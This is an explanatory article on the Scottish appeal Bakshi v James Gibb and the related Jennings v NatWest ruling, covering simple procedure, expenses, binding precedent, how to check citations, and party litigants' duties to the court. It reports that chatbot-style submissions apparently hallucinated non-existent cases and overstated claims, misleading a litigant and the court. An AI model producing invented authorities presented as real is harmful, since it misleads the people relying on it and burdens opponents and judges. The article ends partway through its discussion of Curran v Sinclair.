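# Bakshi v James Gibb and the warning about AI-invented cases in Scottish courts

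## Small civil claims in Scotland and how courts use earlier cases

*Bakshi v James Gibb* is a Scottish appeal ruling of July 2026. Susan Bakshi, who had no lawyer, was in dispute with a property management firm, and Sheriff Principal Nigel Ross refused her appeal. Her written argument was "apparently software-generated" and cited two cases that seemed not to exist. The ruling is one of a series of British decisions about invented cases, meaning cited judgments that no court ever gave.

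People tend to suspect that an invented case came from a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produces text by predicting what comes next. False content that a language model presents as fact is called a hallucination. A hallucinated judgment can include parties, a year and a reference number, all in the right format. The harm it does depends on who is arguing the case and how far earlier judgments bind the judge.

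### From claim form to appeal

Most small disputes over money in Scotland start in one of 39 local sheriff courts. The judge is a sheriff or a summary sheriff, who handles fewer types of case. With few exceptions, anyone suing for £5,000 or less, excluding interest and legal costs, has to use simple procedure, which the Scottish Parliament created in section 72 of the *Courts Reform (Scotland) Act 2014*. The Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service, which runs the courts, promises a "speedy, inexpensive and informal" process in its *Guide to Simple Procedure* and tells readers that they do not need a solicitor.

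The claimant fills in a claim form, normally online, and pays a fee. The respondent receives a copy with a response form, and can dispute the claim, settle it or ask for time to pay. If no response arrives, the claimant can ask the court for a decision. If the respondent disputes the claim, the sheriff may call both sides to a hearing. Court staff will explain the procedure but cannot give legal advice.

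Hearings are less formal than in other civil cases. Under section 77 of the 2014 Act, the usual rules that keep evidence out of court do not apply, and nobody records the evidence. In November 2026 the Inner House, the appeal chamber of the Court of Session (Scotland's highest civil court), considered the limits of this informality in a case about a credit card debt of £3,120. According to Scottish Legal News' *Inner House clarifies use of documentary evidence in simple procedure claims*, the judges held that section 77 alone does not make an unproved document evidence. A sheriff may still take such documents into account where the facts are not genuinely in dispute.

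Appeals go to the Sheriff Appeal Court. Section 82 of the *Courts Reform (Scotland) Act 2014* allows an appeal only against the sheriff's final decision and only on a point of law, so an argument that the sheriff believed the wrong witness will ordinarily fail. Part 16 of the rules in the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service's *Act of Sederunt (Simple Procedure) 2016* gives the losing party four weeks to appeal from the day the court sends out its decision form. The sheriff then drafts a report for the appeal court, setting out the facts, the legal basis of the decision and the legal questions to be answered. Both parties have two weeks to comment on the draft.

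One judge, sitting as an Appeal Sheriff, hears the appeal unless the court orders otherwise. Every sheriff principal (the senior judge of one of Scotland's six sheriffdoms) is automatically an Appeal Sheriff. The Lord President, who heads the Scottish judiciary, can also appoint sheriffs with at least five years' service. The Appeal Sheriff either decides immediately or gives written reasons within four weeks. A further appeal to the Court of Session requires permission.

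Simple procedure becomes harder on appeal. Until then, a person may only have had to describe what happened, such as a washing machine breaking down. But Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service's *The Simple Procedure Appeal Form* has a box for "legal points", and the usual way to support a legal point is to cite a case. People without lawyers do sometimes succeed on appeal. In the Sheriff Appeal Court's *Iain Gray against RW Motor Company Limited* (2026), a car buyer conducted his own appeal after a sheriff had dismissed his claim. He won, and the court ordered the dealer to refund his £99 deposit, as reported in Scottish Legal News' *Sheriff Appeal Court orders refund of online car sale deposit*.

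### Who pays

In Scots law, "expenses" are the legal costs that one party has to pay another. The loser normally pays the winner's. Sheriff Principal Ross applied that rule in the Sheriff Appeal Court in *Mark Jennings against NatWest Group plc* (2025), a failed discrimination claim by a man who had used ChatGPT for his submissions.

In small claims, ministers have softened the rule. For most simple procedure cases, *The Sheriff Court Simple Procedure (Limits on Award of Expenses) Order 2016*, in its current version, has these caps:

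| Value of the claim | Most that the sheriff can award in expenses |
|---|---|
| Up to £300 | Nothing |
| Over £300, up to £1,500 | £150 |
| Over £1,500, up to £3,000 | 10% of the claim |
| Over £3,000, up to £5,000 | No cap |

The caps protect people who argue honestly and lose. Under section 81 of the 2014 Act, a respondent loses this protection by not putting forward a defence, by dropping one or by defending in bad faith. The caps also stop applying if a party behaves unreasonably. If a party asks, a sheriff can lift the caps in a case that raises a difficult question of law or an exceptionally complex question of fact.

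The limits on expenses do not apply to appeals. A person who defends a £1,000 claim in good faith and loses before the sheriff will normally owe no more than £150 in expenses. If the same person appeals and loses again, there is no fixed limit on the expenses of the appeal. Anyone who appeals relying on a chatbot's confident legal analysis therefore risks more money than the first hearing would suggest.

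The caps can also leave a winning claimant worse off for having hired a solicitor. The rules on expenses value a solicitor's work in six-minute units, and the Scottish Civil Justice Council's *Act of Sederunt (Taxation of Judicial Expenses Rules) (Amendment) 2026* raises the value of a unit from £18.00 to £22.10. At the new rate, £150 covers about forty minutes of a solicitor's time, or less after the court fee is deducted. The client has to pay the rest.

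### People without lawyers

A party litigant is a person or firm that conducts its own case in a Scottish court without a lawyer. The definition in the *Act of Sederunt (Sheriff Appeal Court Rules) 2021* is narrower and covers only individuals. A company without a lawyer appears through a lay representative. In the Sheriff Appeal Court's *The Registrar of Companies for Scotland against Ross Group Scotland Ltd* (2026), for example, a director argued the company's appeal over £1,386.90 in late filing penalties. A party litigant may ask the court to let a lay supporter sit with them, take notes and quietly advise. Lay representatives and supporters must not take payment from the party they help.

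In small claims, many people lack a lawyer because they are told they can do without one and the system makes it expensive to hire one anyway. Other causes also affect cases outside simple procedure. Pentland (2026), in *Lord President's address to the Royal Faculty of Procurators*, a speech to Glasgow lawyers, named the cost of instructing a lawyer and a scarcity of lawyers in some remote areas and some kinds of work, including civil legal aid. Legal aid is public money that pays for a lawyer when the client cannot. Stevenson, in *Party litigants burden Scotland's civil courts*, blames the Scottish government for neglecting legal aid rates for decades, until lawyers could no longer afford to offer the service. Stevenson's article is a combative opinion piece, but it supports Pentland's point that legal aid lawyers are scarce.

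Figures on people who go to court without a solicitor are incomplete. Lord Pentland cited a survey of 1,013 adults in Scotland for Consumer Scotland, a consumer body. Of these, 48% had experienced a legal problem between 2021 and 2023, 37% were not confident of a good outcome across a range of legal situations, and 24% did not consider the justice system accessible. The Scottish Government's *Civil justice statistics in Scotland 2022-23* records 13,149 grants of civil legal aid in that year, most of them for sheriff court cases. Neither source gives the number of people who appear in court without a solicitor. The Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service only recently began to publish how often pursuers and defenders have one, a change it announced in *Debt actions make up over a quarter of civil business* (April 2026).

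The evidence for family disputes is rougher. In Scottish Legal News' *Surge in parents representing themselves in Scottish family courts*, the organiser of a parents' group reports that more than half of those at its monthly meetings say they have had to become party litigants. People who attend such meetings are not a random sample, and a custody dispute is very different from a claim over a £99 deposit.

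The Lord President reported "a marked rise" in party litigants who use AI tools to write material for the courts, but gave no figure. He was sympathetic because many of them have a legitimate legal point and cannot afford to pay someone to argue it, and he worried that ChatGPT's often inaccurate output would obscure that point. In *Jennings*, the Sheriff Appeal Court accepted that it should make some allowance for litigants without a lawyer, but added that it must always balance the rights of both sides.

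### Why an earlier judgment can decide a case

Courts follow earlier judgments so that the same legal question gets the same answer whichever judge hears it. People can then predict how a court would decide their dispute, and often settle it without going to court. An authority is an earlier judgment or piece of legislation that a party cites to support a legal argument. A judge must follow a binding authority even if they disagree with it, but can decide not to follow one that is only persuasive.

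Under section 48 of the 2014 Act, the Sheriff Appeal Court's decisions on the law bind every sheriff in Scotland and every justice of the peace court (the lowest criminal court). They also bind the Sheriff Appeal Court itself in later cases, unless more Appeal Sheriffs are sitting than made the earlier decision. A ruling by a single Appeal Sheriff therefore binds the next single Appeal Sheriff, but a bench of three can overrule it. Section 48 does not make these decisions binding on the Court of Session, which is a higher court.

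A dispute over £87.75 shows how strictly the judges treat earlier decisions. In the Sheriff Appeal Court's *Cabot Financial (UK) Limited against Jordan Walls* (2025), a debt purchase company had won an undefended claim and wanted £386.60 in expenses. The rules reduce solicitors' charges by a percentage in small cases, but a single Appeal Sheriff had already held in *Johnstone* that the reductions did not apply to undefended claims. The summary sheriff thought *Johnstone* was wrong, so he used a general discretion in the rules to make the reductions anyway and awarded £298.85.

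Three Appeal Sheriffs held that the summary sheriff had made a legal error by not following *Johnstone*, which bound him even though he believed it was mistaken. As a bench of three, they could reconsider *Johnstone* themselves, and they decided that it was mistaken. The company won its appeal but received no more money, because the summary sheriff had been right about the reductions.

The same case dealt with what counts as an obiter remark, a judge's comment that was not needed to decide the case and so does not bind later courts. The company's counsel argued that anything the three judges said about *Johnstone* would be obiter. The judges disagreed, because they could not fix the sum due without working out what the rules meant, so their view of *Johnstone* was part of the decision. A warning about AI in a case decided on another issue will usually be obiter, however stern it is, because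 the judge did not need it to reach the result.

A larger bench's power to overrule a smaller one is also limited. Scottish Legal News' *Sheriff Appeal Court rules it is unable to overturn its own earlier decision* reports a medical negligence case in which the pursuer wanted five Appeal Sheriffs to reconsider what three had decided earlier in the same action. Sheriff Principal Aisha Anwar refused, holding that section 48 concerns decisions in separate cases. She thought that letting a court reopen its own rulings would create uncertainty and undermine confidence that judicial decisions are final.

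A sheriff must follow a Sheriff Appeal Court decision on the point in dispute. If a party cites an invented one, neither the sheriff nor the other side can safely ignore it until someone has checked whether it exists.

### Checking a citation

[2025] SAC (Civ) 41 is a neutral citation, the official reference that identifies a judgment independently of any publisher's law reports. The year is in square brackets, SAC stands for Sheriff Appeal Court, (Civ) marks a civil case, and 41 is the judgment's number in that year's civil series.

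The next step is to find the judgment on the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service website, where this number leads to the *Jennings* ruling. The heading confirms the match because it gives the citation, the parties' names, the name of Sheriff Principal N A Ross and the date, 21 November 2025. It also gives a separate case number, EDI-A998-24, which is not part of the citation. If a party had cited the case with the wrong names or year, the heading would show the mismatch.

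The next step, which people skip, is to read the case. Suppose the party cites *Jennings* for the claim that ChatGPT can muddle a legal argument. In paragraph 10, the judge wrote that the use of ChatGPT had served to "complicate and obscure the true analysis of the issues". Pentland quoted this passage in his speech, but changed "the issues" to "legal issues" and turned a finding about one man's submissions into a remark about the "potential" of ChatGPT submissions in general. These small changes don't matter here, but they show that even the country's most senior judge can depart from a case's wording. The appeal failed because the claim had no proper legal basis, so the remark in paragraph 10 wasn't needed for the result and is obiter.

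A citation can fail this check in three ways. The most obvious is that the case does not exist, so no judgment matches its name or number. But a failed search does not prove that a case was invented. *Johnstone* was real and bound every sheriff in Scotland, yet the judges who overruled it identified it only by a court case number, PER-SG365-23. Someone searching for a neutral citation could easily have concluded that a chatbot had made it up. In *Jennings* the judge wrote only that at least three of the cited cases "appear to be non-existent".

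A wrong reference can also belong to another case. Dropping the last digit from [2025] SAC (Civ) 41 gives [2025] SAC (Civ) 4, another genuine decision by the same judge. It is about a surveyors' bill for £722.40, according to Scottish Legal News' *Owner of 'unmarketable' property loses appeal against order to pay surveyors*. A tired solicitor can drop a digit as easily as a language model can, so a wrong number alone proves little about where a document came from.

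The remaining possibility is that the case is real and correctly cited but does not support the point. For example, a party might cite *Jennings* as authority that Scottish courts refuse to consider arguments written with ChatGPT. The judgment does discuss ChatGPT, but Sheriff Principal Ross said only that the submissions required caution, and he went on to answer each ground of appeal. Searching for the citation would not reveal the error, so someone has to read the judgment to find it. On appeal, where expenses are not capped, they can include the time a solicitor spends doing so.

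## The Bakshi appeal and what the sheriff principal said

Susan Bakshi sued the property management firm James Gibb for £4,995, arguing that it was unfair to make her contribute to certain insurance costs for properties she did not own. She lost, appealed without a lawyer and lost again. These details come from a Scottish Legal News report, *Sheriff warns against AI-generated arguments after fake cases cited*, which quotes Sheriff Principal Ross but gives no neutral citation for his judgment. Anyone searching for the judgment should try more than one company name, because the news report uses the name James Gibb Management Ltd, while James Gibb's customer guide, *Communal Insurance Cover and Claims Process* (2024), uses James Gibb Property Management Ltd.

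The claim was £5 below the limit for simple procedure, so it was almost certainly a simple procedure case, although Scottish Legal News does not say so. Bakshi therefore needed a point of law to appeal. She had to identify a legal rule that James Gibb had broken, and a charge that felt unfair was not enough unless a rule made fairness the test.

### Property factors and common insurance

People who own flats in Scotland normally own them outright, usually with no landlord to look after the roof and stairs. Many buildings therefore have a property factor, a business that manages the shared parts for the owners. The factor arranges repairs, cleaning and insurance, and bills each owner for a share. According to James Gibb's customer guide, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, authorises the company for insurance mediation only. James Gibb therefore arranges the cover,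 and an insurance company carries the risk.

The main statute is the Property Factors (Scotland) Act 2011. James Gibb's *Written Statement of Services* (2023) sets out a factor's basic duties, which are to register, comply with a Code of Conduct and give every homeowner a written statement of its services and terms. Not every business that manages flats is legally a property factor. Lord Menzies (2020) gave the Inner House's opinion in *Appeal by Proven Properties (Scotland) Ltd*, which concerned a developer that had built a block of 15 flats in 2007. Scottish Legal News' *Inner House rules property development firm that managed flats* explains that the developer took over the management from another firm in 2011. Two tribunals had held that this made it a property factor bound by the Code, but the Inner House disagreed.

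A homeowner who thinks that a registered factor has broken the Code can complain to the Housing and Property Chamber of the First-tier Tribunal, a specialist body separate from the sheriff court. The tribunal can order the factor to put things right and, where appropriate, pay the homeowner. A Glasgow flat owner who represented herself used this route against James Gibb's residential business in a case that the First-tier Tribunal for Scotland (2026) heard on 11 June 2026. The Code has a section on insurance, and a listing by the First-tier Tribunal for Scotland shows that James Gibb has faced complaints under it before.

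The tribunal and the sheriff decide different questions. A factor might break the Code by badly explaining a charge that the owner legally has to pay. An owner whose main complaint is an unclear insurance bill may therefore do better at the tribunal than in a claim for money before a sheriff. Scottish Legal News does not report whether Bakshi had tried the tribunal.

### Where the power to charge comes from

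A factor's right to bill for common insurance usually comes from the owners' title deeds. When a developer first sells the homes in a new building or estate, it typically registers a deed of conditions, which contains rules for sharing costs. An obligation to share costs that passes from each owner to the next is called a real burden, and it binds buyers whether or not they have read the deed.

James Gibb tells owners to read its *Written Statement* (2024) together with their deed of conditions, which may set out more specifically how their development is managed. Ross & Liddell, another Glasgow factor, arranges a common buildings policy if the owners request one or if a deed of conditions or title deed requires it.

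The Tenements (Scotland) Act 2004 also supplies default rules for buildings divided into flats. *Tenement and Real Burdens* explains that the title deeds mostly decide how much of the Act applies to a particular building, with insurance among the few exceptions. Section 18 requires each owner to insure their flat for the cost of rebuilding it, and allows them to do so through a common policy for the whole building. After a fire, the owners will struggle to rebuild the tenement if one of them had no insurance.

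Under any common policy, owners help pay to insure properties that are not theirs. If twelve owners share a £6,000 premium equally, each pays £500, and eleven-twelfths of that goes to insuring other people's flats. In return, the neighbours pay eleven-twelfths of the cost of insuring that owner's flat. The arrangement looks less fair if the flats differ greatly in size, or if the policy also covers a second block with a worse claims record. Scottish Legal News does not make clear which properties Bakshi had in mind.

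Which costs an owner shares can depend on how a deed uses a single word. In a decision about a building called High Riggs, the First-tier Tribunal for Scotland recorded that the developer had called each stair a block, so that one address was "Block 1". The deed of conditions, however, used "the Block of Flats" for the entire building and covered the costs of that building's common areas. An owner in Block 1 could easily expect to pay for one stair and then receive a bill for a share of the whole building's common costs.

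The Law Society of Scotland's *Appeal court upholds amenity area maintenance burden* covers a dispute about open ground on a housing estate. A company called Greenbelt owned the ground, and the title deeds required the homeowners to pay shares of the cost of maintaining it. The homeowners complained of a monopoly, but Sheriff Principal Turnbull, who gave the appeal court's opinion, said the monopoly came from Greenbelt's ownership of the ground, not from the deed. The court also rejected the homeowners' argument that the obligation was too uncertain to enforce.

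But an argument based on uncertainty can succeed. A land services company used simple procedure to sue two owners on an estate in Dalkeith for the balance of their share of an annual maintenance charge. According to Scottish Legal News' *Proprietors sued for payment of property maintenance charge win appeal*, three judges in the Sheriff Appeal Court held that the charging clause in the title deeds was "void for uncertainty" and that the owners had to pay nothing.

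The Dalkeith decision might have been a useful authority for Bakshi, depending on the wording of her own deeds. It concerned a shared bill and a small claim, went in the homeowners' favour, and came from a court whose rulings bind every sheriff.

### Why the claim failed

On the merits, Scottish Legal News reports only the conclusion that the company had not acted unlawfully. It does not explain whether the right to charge came from a deed of conditions, a decision by the owners or something else. Scots law allows title deeds to make people pay for things they do not own, so Bakshi's central complaint could not have been enough by itself. She would have needed a further argument, for instance that her deed did not cover the charge or that James Gibb had miscalculated her share.

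Sheriff Principal Ross refused the appeal and ordered Bakshi to pay the expenses of the appeal hearing. No cap applied, and the news report doesn't give the amount. It mentions no fine, finding of contempt of court or increase in expenses because of the invented cases, so as far as it shows, she faced the same order as any other appellant who loses.

### Eleven pages of argument

The sheriff principal first criticised the quality of the submissions. He called some "incoherent" and "irrelevant", and others "misleading" and "poorly focused". He described the 11-page written argument as "over-generalised and overstated". These faults don't depend on the invented cases, and many arguments written by humans have them even when every citation is correct.

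Overgeneralising is an especially serious mistake in a dispute about a property factor, because so much depends on the exact words of one deed. A page on the general duty of businesses to treat customers fairly may be well written but omit the clause that decides the case. The other side also has to read it. If a solicitor spent two hours reading 11 pages and searching for two cases that could not be found, that would add £442 to the expenses at the new rate of £22.10 per six-minute unit.

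He then wrote that it was "a matter of regret" that the argument had "encouraged the appellant to believe" in her claim. Scottish Legal News paraphrases the end of this sentence in brackets as "her claim was sound", so the judge's exact words may have been narrower.

This is the most sympathetic part of the criticism, because it treats her as having been misled by the text as well as having presented it. It is also a causal claim that would be hard to prove. Bakshi presumably believed in her claim when she first sued. The 11 pages may have strengthened that belief without creating it, or persuaded her that an appeal was worth the risk. Still, the concern is reasonable. A person who has already lost once needs a frank opinion about the chances of winning on a point of law, and 11 pages of overstated argument would make those chances look better than they were.

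He then came to the "more serious point", that "two of the cases cited in submissions appear to be non-existent". The news report does not name the two cases or explain what Bakshi had cited them for.

He finished by writing, "Every litigant must take responsibility for their own submissions." He said a litigant does not escape that responsibility by "adopting material prepared by a third party, or a software programme". People who adopt a document as their own argument in court are responsible for its contents, whoever drafted it. That would include a page copied from a website or a draft by a relative. Sheriff Principal Ross did not need a new rule for AI to reach this result, and he does not seem to have made one.

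The law firm CMS's *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd* describes an English case in which the judge reasoned in much the same way. A litigation friend, who conducts a case for a party who cannot conduct it alone, had to answer for a false authority. He told the High Court that this was not his failure, because the applicant had filed the document herself with help from "various people". The court rejected this and held that he was just as much in control of the document, "whether with the help of unidentified lawyers, or AI, or both". Because his control was enough, the court did not have to establish who or what had written the text.

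### Did a language model write it?

Bakshi's argument was probably AI-generated, but nobody seems to have established this. The judge's description of it as "apparently software-generated" is an inference. Scottish Legal News reports no admission by Bakshi and no finding about which program she used, if any. Its report uses the term "AI-generated" in the headline and opening sentence, but the passages it quotes from the judgment say "software-generated" and "a software programme" instead.

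The conclusion that a chatbot invented the cases assumes that a chatbot wrote the argument and that the same chatbot made up the two cases. Both assumptions are plausible, because long, general, overconfident text and citations to cases that nobody can find are typical of a language model answering a legal question. But a person could also have pasted two bad references from elsewhere into a chatbot's draft, or taken the whole document from someone who had used a chatbot without mentioning it. The judge's reference to "a third party" is consistent with that.

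The word "appear" is a further hedge, since a failed search does not prove that a case was invented. A citation can also be partly right. According to CMS, one of the false authorities in *Taiwo* was a supposed Court of Appeal judgment between two named parties. No such judgment existed, although the same parties had been in a county court case.

The barrister Matthew Lee includes *Bakshi* in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), a collection of confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents. Lee warns that inclusion "does not establish that any person used AI", and asks readers to distinguish between findings, admissions, allegations and possibilities. By that standard, *Bakshi* is a suspected case. In *Jennings*, an earlier ruling by the same judge, the use of ChatGPT was not in doubt.

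A court that wanted certainty could ask the litigant how the document was produced, or ask for a copy of the case. The High Court asked for a copy in *Taiwo* before a hearing in November, but received none. Asking for a copy is the better test because it directly checks whether the case exists, and an honest litigant who has made a typing error can pass it. The news report does not mention either step in *Bakshi*. Sheriff Principal Ross did not need them, since on his approach Bakshi was responsible for the text whether or not a program had written it.

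### Whether the warning binds anyone

The appeal failed because the company had not acted unlawfully, and the order for expenses did not depend on misconduct. Going by the account in Scottish Legal News, the warning about invented cases was therefore obiter, meaning it was not needed to decide the case. It does not bind sheriffs in later cases, but they can still quote it, and many probably will because it comes from a sheriff principal.

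If her whole appeal had rested on the two cases, their non-existence would have been a reason for refusing it, and what the judge said about that would have been part of the basis for his decision. Even then, his remarks on responsibility and duty would have gone further than the decision required. If he had increased the expenses because of the false citations, or refused to consider the written argument, he would have had to rely on some principle about litigants' responsibility, and that principle would have carried more weight in later cases. Nothing in the news report suggests that he did either.

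The cases failed to help Bakshi because someone noticed them, so the fact that they did not change the result does not make them harmless.

### Does a party litigant owe the court a duty?

In the most far-reaching sentence of the judgment, the sheriff principal wrote that trying to influence a judicial decision with false material "must raise fundamental questions of breach of duty to the court". He applied this to material presented "knowingly or carelessly". He did not hold that Bakshi had breached a duty, and Scottish Legal News reports no finding on whether she had known that the cases were false or had merely failed to check. The quoted passages also do not explain what the duty is or where it comes from.

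Deciding how to deal with false citations would be easy if Bakshi were a lawyer. Lawyers owe professional duties to the court, and in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* the English High Court dealt with what happens when they cite false cases. But Bakshi has no professional body to discipline her, and no one trained her to look up a judgment.

Every party clearly owes some duty. The simple procedure rules require parties to be honest with each other and with the sheriff, and no judge would accept that people without lawyers may lie. That duty covers someone who "knowingly" cites an invented case. It does not cover someone who does so "carelessly", because a person who copies a case from a chatbot and sincerely believes that it exists is mistaken but honest. To call this a breach of duty, a court has to hold that party litigants must take reasonable care over what they cite,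 which goes well beyond a duty not to lie.

There is a decent argument for going that far. A false citation causes the other side the same trouble and takes up as much of the judge's time, whoever wrote it. A solicitor is a professional who answers for the document, but a party litigant has nobody else to answer for it. If the party owes no duty of care, nobody in the case is responsible for making sure that the authorities exist, and the burden falls on an opponent who did nothing wrong. The law firm MFMac (2026), discussing a Sheriff Appeal Court decision in a dispute over payments for a Volvo, [2026] SAC (Civ) 21, notes that people who choose to represent themselves must also comply with the rules of procedure.

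The argument against is that lawyers accept strict obligations in return for training and the right to appear for others. Party litigants often represent themselves because they cannot afford anything else, so it is odd to say that they have accepted a professional standard. Courts already recognise the difference by showing party litigants some patience, though they do not act as their advisers. Scottish Legal News' *Judge should not act as party litigant’s legal adviser* covers an appeal in which a man's entire ground was "unfair judges decision". The judge who gave him permission to appeal observed that a party litigant cannot be expected to know the rules as well as a qualified lawyer, and thought the court should encourage such a person to put a workable argument into proper form. The appeal judges would not go that far, and refused the appeal.

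The court will not write an argument for people like Bakshi, and a solicitor may cost more than their claim is worth, but a chatbot will produce 11 pages for free. A strict duty of care would penalise them for using the only help they can afford, but with no duty at all, James Gibb and other opponents would have to pay to check the chatbot's output, at least until the court awarded expenses.

A narrower duty seems more sensible than either. Courts could require party litigants to confirm that each case they cite exists, and to withdraw it promptly if they cannot produce a copy. Most people who can use a chatbot can also search a court's website. Requiring them to ensure that every case supports their point would be much harder on them, because that takes legal judgment, and expecting them to volunteer cases that damage their own side, as lawyers must, would be harder still. The quoted passages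 do not show that Sheriff Principal Ross had this division in mind, but it would give "carelessly" a meaning that a person without legal training could act on.

The consequences of a breach are just as unclear. A court can order expenses, but the loser normally pays those anyway. It can also treat serious misconduct as contempt of court, and the law firm Beale & Co warns that even good-faith errors may expose a party to contempt. There are few sanctions between these two, since a party litigant has no professional licence that could be taken away.

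A court can also avoid the problem by giving an express order. Sheriff Principal Ross and two other judges decided *Carolann Curran against Christopher Sinclair and Christina McIntosh* (2026) in the Sheriff Appeal Court on 7 July 2026. The court criticised the excessive latitude given to a disruptive litigant over more than four years of procedure. According to Scottish Legal News' *Sheriff Appeal Court criticises ‘unacceptably’ excessive latitude afforded to disruptive litigant*, courts may direct litigants to cite only authorities that they have read, understood and lodged with the court.

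Such a direction would have caught Bakshi's two cases, because nobody can lodge a copy of a judgment that does not exist. The judge also would not have to decide what an unwritten duty requires of a layperson, because the order would state it. But the judge has to make the direction before the written argument arrives, and in a small appeal by someone with no history of trouble, the invented case may be the first sign of a problem.

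## The same judge's earlier ruling in Jennings v NatWest

Sheriff Principal Ross had dealt with invented cases eight months before *Bakshi*. In *Jennings*, which he decided on 21 November 2025, a man without a lawyer wanted NatWest to remove Pride displays from a branch in Herne Bay, Kent, and to pay him £35,000 for distress, anxiety and inconvenience. The man relied on the Equality Act 2010, which can require a business to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people.

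The claim was far above the £5,000 limit for simple procedure, so he had to use the more formal process for larger claims. The pursuer (the person suing) sets out the facts and legal basis of the claim in documents called pleadings. The court can then hold a debate, a hearing on whether the claim would succeed in law if the pursuer proved every fact in it. After a debate, a sheriff in Edinburgh dismissed the claim without hearing evidence.

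### Why the claim failed

The man had sued NatWest Group plc, the parent company, whose legal home is Edinburgh. A different company ran the branch, and he never identified it. On appeal he tried to fill this gap with sections 111 and 112 of the Act, under which a person can be liable for instructing, causing or inducing someone else's breach, or for knowingly helping them commit it.

Those sections could make a parent company liable, but he needed facts to use them. The Sheriff Appeal Court's opinion records that his complaint had narrowed to the layout of one branch, where customers could not avoid the displays on their way to the counter queue. Yet he blamed a nationwide policy. Ross held that owning the group was not enough. The man had to identify something that NatWest Group itself had done to cause that layout, and he had not.

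He also failed to give fair notice, meaning enough detail for the other side to investigate the claim and prepare a defence. He relied on disability and religious belief together, although the Act treats them as separate characteristics. He did not explain how they interacted or how the displays had caused the harm. A bank cannot judge whether an adjustment is reasonable until it knows what difficulty the adjustment is meant to solve. The remedy was also unclear, because he suggested moving the displays temporarily but asked the court for a ban.

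Jennings tried to fix these problems by amending his pleadings. The sheriff had refused a first attempt, made during the debate, because Jennings had known about the objections beforehand and could not explain what his complaint was. He lodged a second, much longer amendment on 29 September 2025, more than two months into the appeal and after both sides had put in written submissions. NatWest therefore had to answer two versions of the case. Ross called the delay inexcusable and held that the new version would have failed even if it had arrived on time.

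(The opinion dates the visit to the branch to 16 August 2025. This must be a slip, since the appeal had begun on 23 July.)

### What Ross wrote about ChatGPT

None of those reasons depended on AI. Ross discussed ChatGPT only in the tenth of the opinion's 26 paragraphs, as part of his summary of the man's arguments.

Ross began by advising caution because the man had used ChatGPT for his submissions. He cited the man's own disclosure of this in a supplementary submission. Ross did not record whether anyone had asked for the disclosure, or how much of the text ChatGPT had written.

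He called ChatGPT an "artificial-intelligence database", but it is a language model and can produce a convincing name for a case that does not exist. A search of a database of judgments would not find such a case. A litigant who thinks of ChatGPT as a database therefore has much less reason to check its answers.

Ross then wrote that the use of ChatGPT "may explain" why the submissions were so general. They consisted largely of "free-form legal propositions" with little connection to the facts. He linked ChatGPT only to the submissions and did not find that it had written the pleadings or the amendment, so the opinion gives no basis for saying that the man lost his case because of ChatGPT.

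It probably didn't help. He needed to explain who had decided where the displays would stand in one branch in Kent. He couldn't get that from general equality law, or from a chatbot unless he had already told it the answer. Ross was firmer about the effect on the court, stating that the true issues had become harder to see.

Ross ended with a single sentence on the cases that seemed not to exist, of which there were at least three. He did not name them or explain what the man had cited them for. He also did not say that ChatGPT had made them up, although that is the most likely explanation when a litigant has admitted using it.

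Ross did not penalise the man for them. He made the usual order for expenses against the losing party, and did not increase the expenses, raise the possibility of contempt of court or restrict what the man could lodge in future. The expenses could still have been substantial, because they were not capped.

### How much allowance courts make

Ross considered the man's lack of a lawyer only when he came to the late amendment. He cited *Barton v Wright Hassall*, a 2018 UK Supreme Court decision about an email, on balancing some allowance for people without lawyers against protection for the other side.

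Lord Sumption (2018) gave the majority judgment in *Barton v Wright Hassall LLP*. Mr Barton, who represented himself, was suing his former solicitors for negligence and had until 25 June 2013 to serve the claim form (formally deliver it to the other side). On 24 June he emailed it to the lawyers acting for the firm. The English rules allowed service by email only if the recipient had agreed in writing beforehand, and these lawyers had not. They told him so on 4 July. By then the claim form had expired, and the courts assumed it was too late to start again.

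The Supreme Court refused, by three votes to two, to treat the email as good service. *No special treatment for LiPs* (2018), a note from the barristers at KBW Chambers, quotes the central passage. Lord Sumption recognised that cuts to legal aid had left some people with little choice but to represent themselves. He said that not having a lawyer could often justify allowances in managing a case and conducting hearings, but would not usually justify "a lower standard of compliance with rules or orders of the court", because any indulgence to one side disadvantages the other. He made an exception for rules that are particularly inaccessible or obscure.

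The two dissenting judges did not want a softer standard for litigants in person either. One of them, Lord Briggs, wrote that it would be unfair to have one attitude to compliance for people with lawyers and another for people without. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, *Barton (Appellant) v Wright Hassall LLP (Respondent)* (2018), they disagreed with the majority because they thought the email had achieved all the purposes of service and the firm would gain a windfall if the claim failed on this point. All five judges accepted the principle but disagreed about what should happen to a man who had broken a rule without causing much harm.

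*Barton* concerned English procedural rules, so it is persuasive in Scotland rather than binding. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *All litigants are equal but some more so*, practitioners were eager to learn whether party litigants would still receive more leeway than others. A Court of Session judge soon relied on *Barton* when refusing a party litigant permission to appeal in a damages claim against RBS. As quoted in Scottish Legal News' *Party litigant refused permission to appeal to Court of Session*, she took it to mean that special indulgence for party litigants would make the court system unfair. Her reading is harsher than that of Lord Sumption, who expected judges to make allowances in hearings. Ross kept both halves of the principle in *Jennings*.

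The allowance has a firmer basis in small claims, where the simple procedure rules published by the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service require the sheriff to make sure that people without legal representation are not unfairly disadvantaged. The rule did not cover the man in *Jennings*, whose claim was too large, but it probably covered Bakshi when her case was before the sheriff.

A second ruling by the same judge in July 2026 illustrates what the allowance includes. Sheriff Principal Ross (2026), in *MJM 4x4 Breaker Limited against Leonardo Bellinati*, considered a simple procedure claim for £2,044, the price of a vehicle engine. The buyer had no lawyer and said he was too ill to take part. The court had arranged remote hearings so that he could attend from home, and Ross listed other help he could have used, such as breaks, written submissions or a lay representative. But the buyer had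 twice said he would not attend, and after a year the seller had neither the engine nor the money. Ross upheld the sheriff's refusal to reopen the case.

Courts are therefore fairly lenient about how a person takes part, but much stricter about keeping the case moving and making sure the other side knows what it has to answer. The man in *Jennings*, for example, received permission to appeal after missing the deadline, but he still had to say what NatWest Group had done.

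### When patience harms the other side

A week before the engine case, Ross sat with two other judges in *Curran v Sinclair*, [2026] SAC (Civ) 45. The pursuer wanted a court order and damages over what she said were false reports to the police. The Sheriff Appeal Court considered the underlying events relatively trivial, but they had led to five years of procedure, with roughly 30 procedural hearings and hearings on contested motions. Her submissions at the end of the evidence ran to 150 pages.

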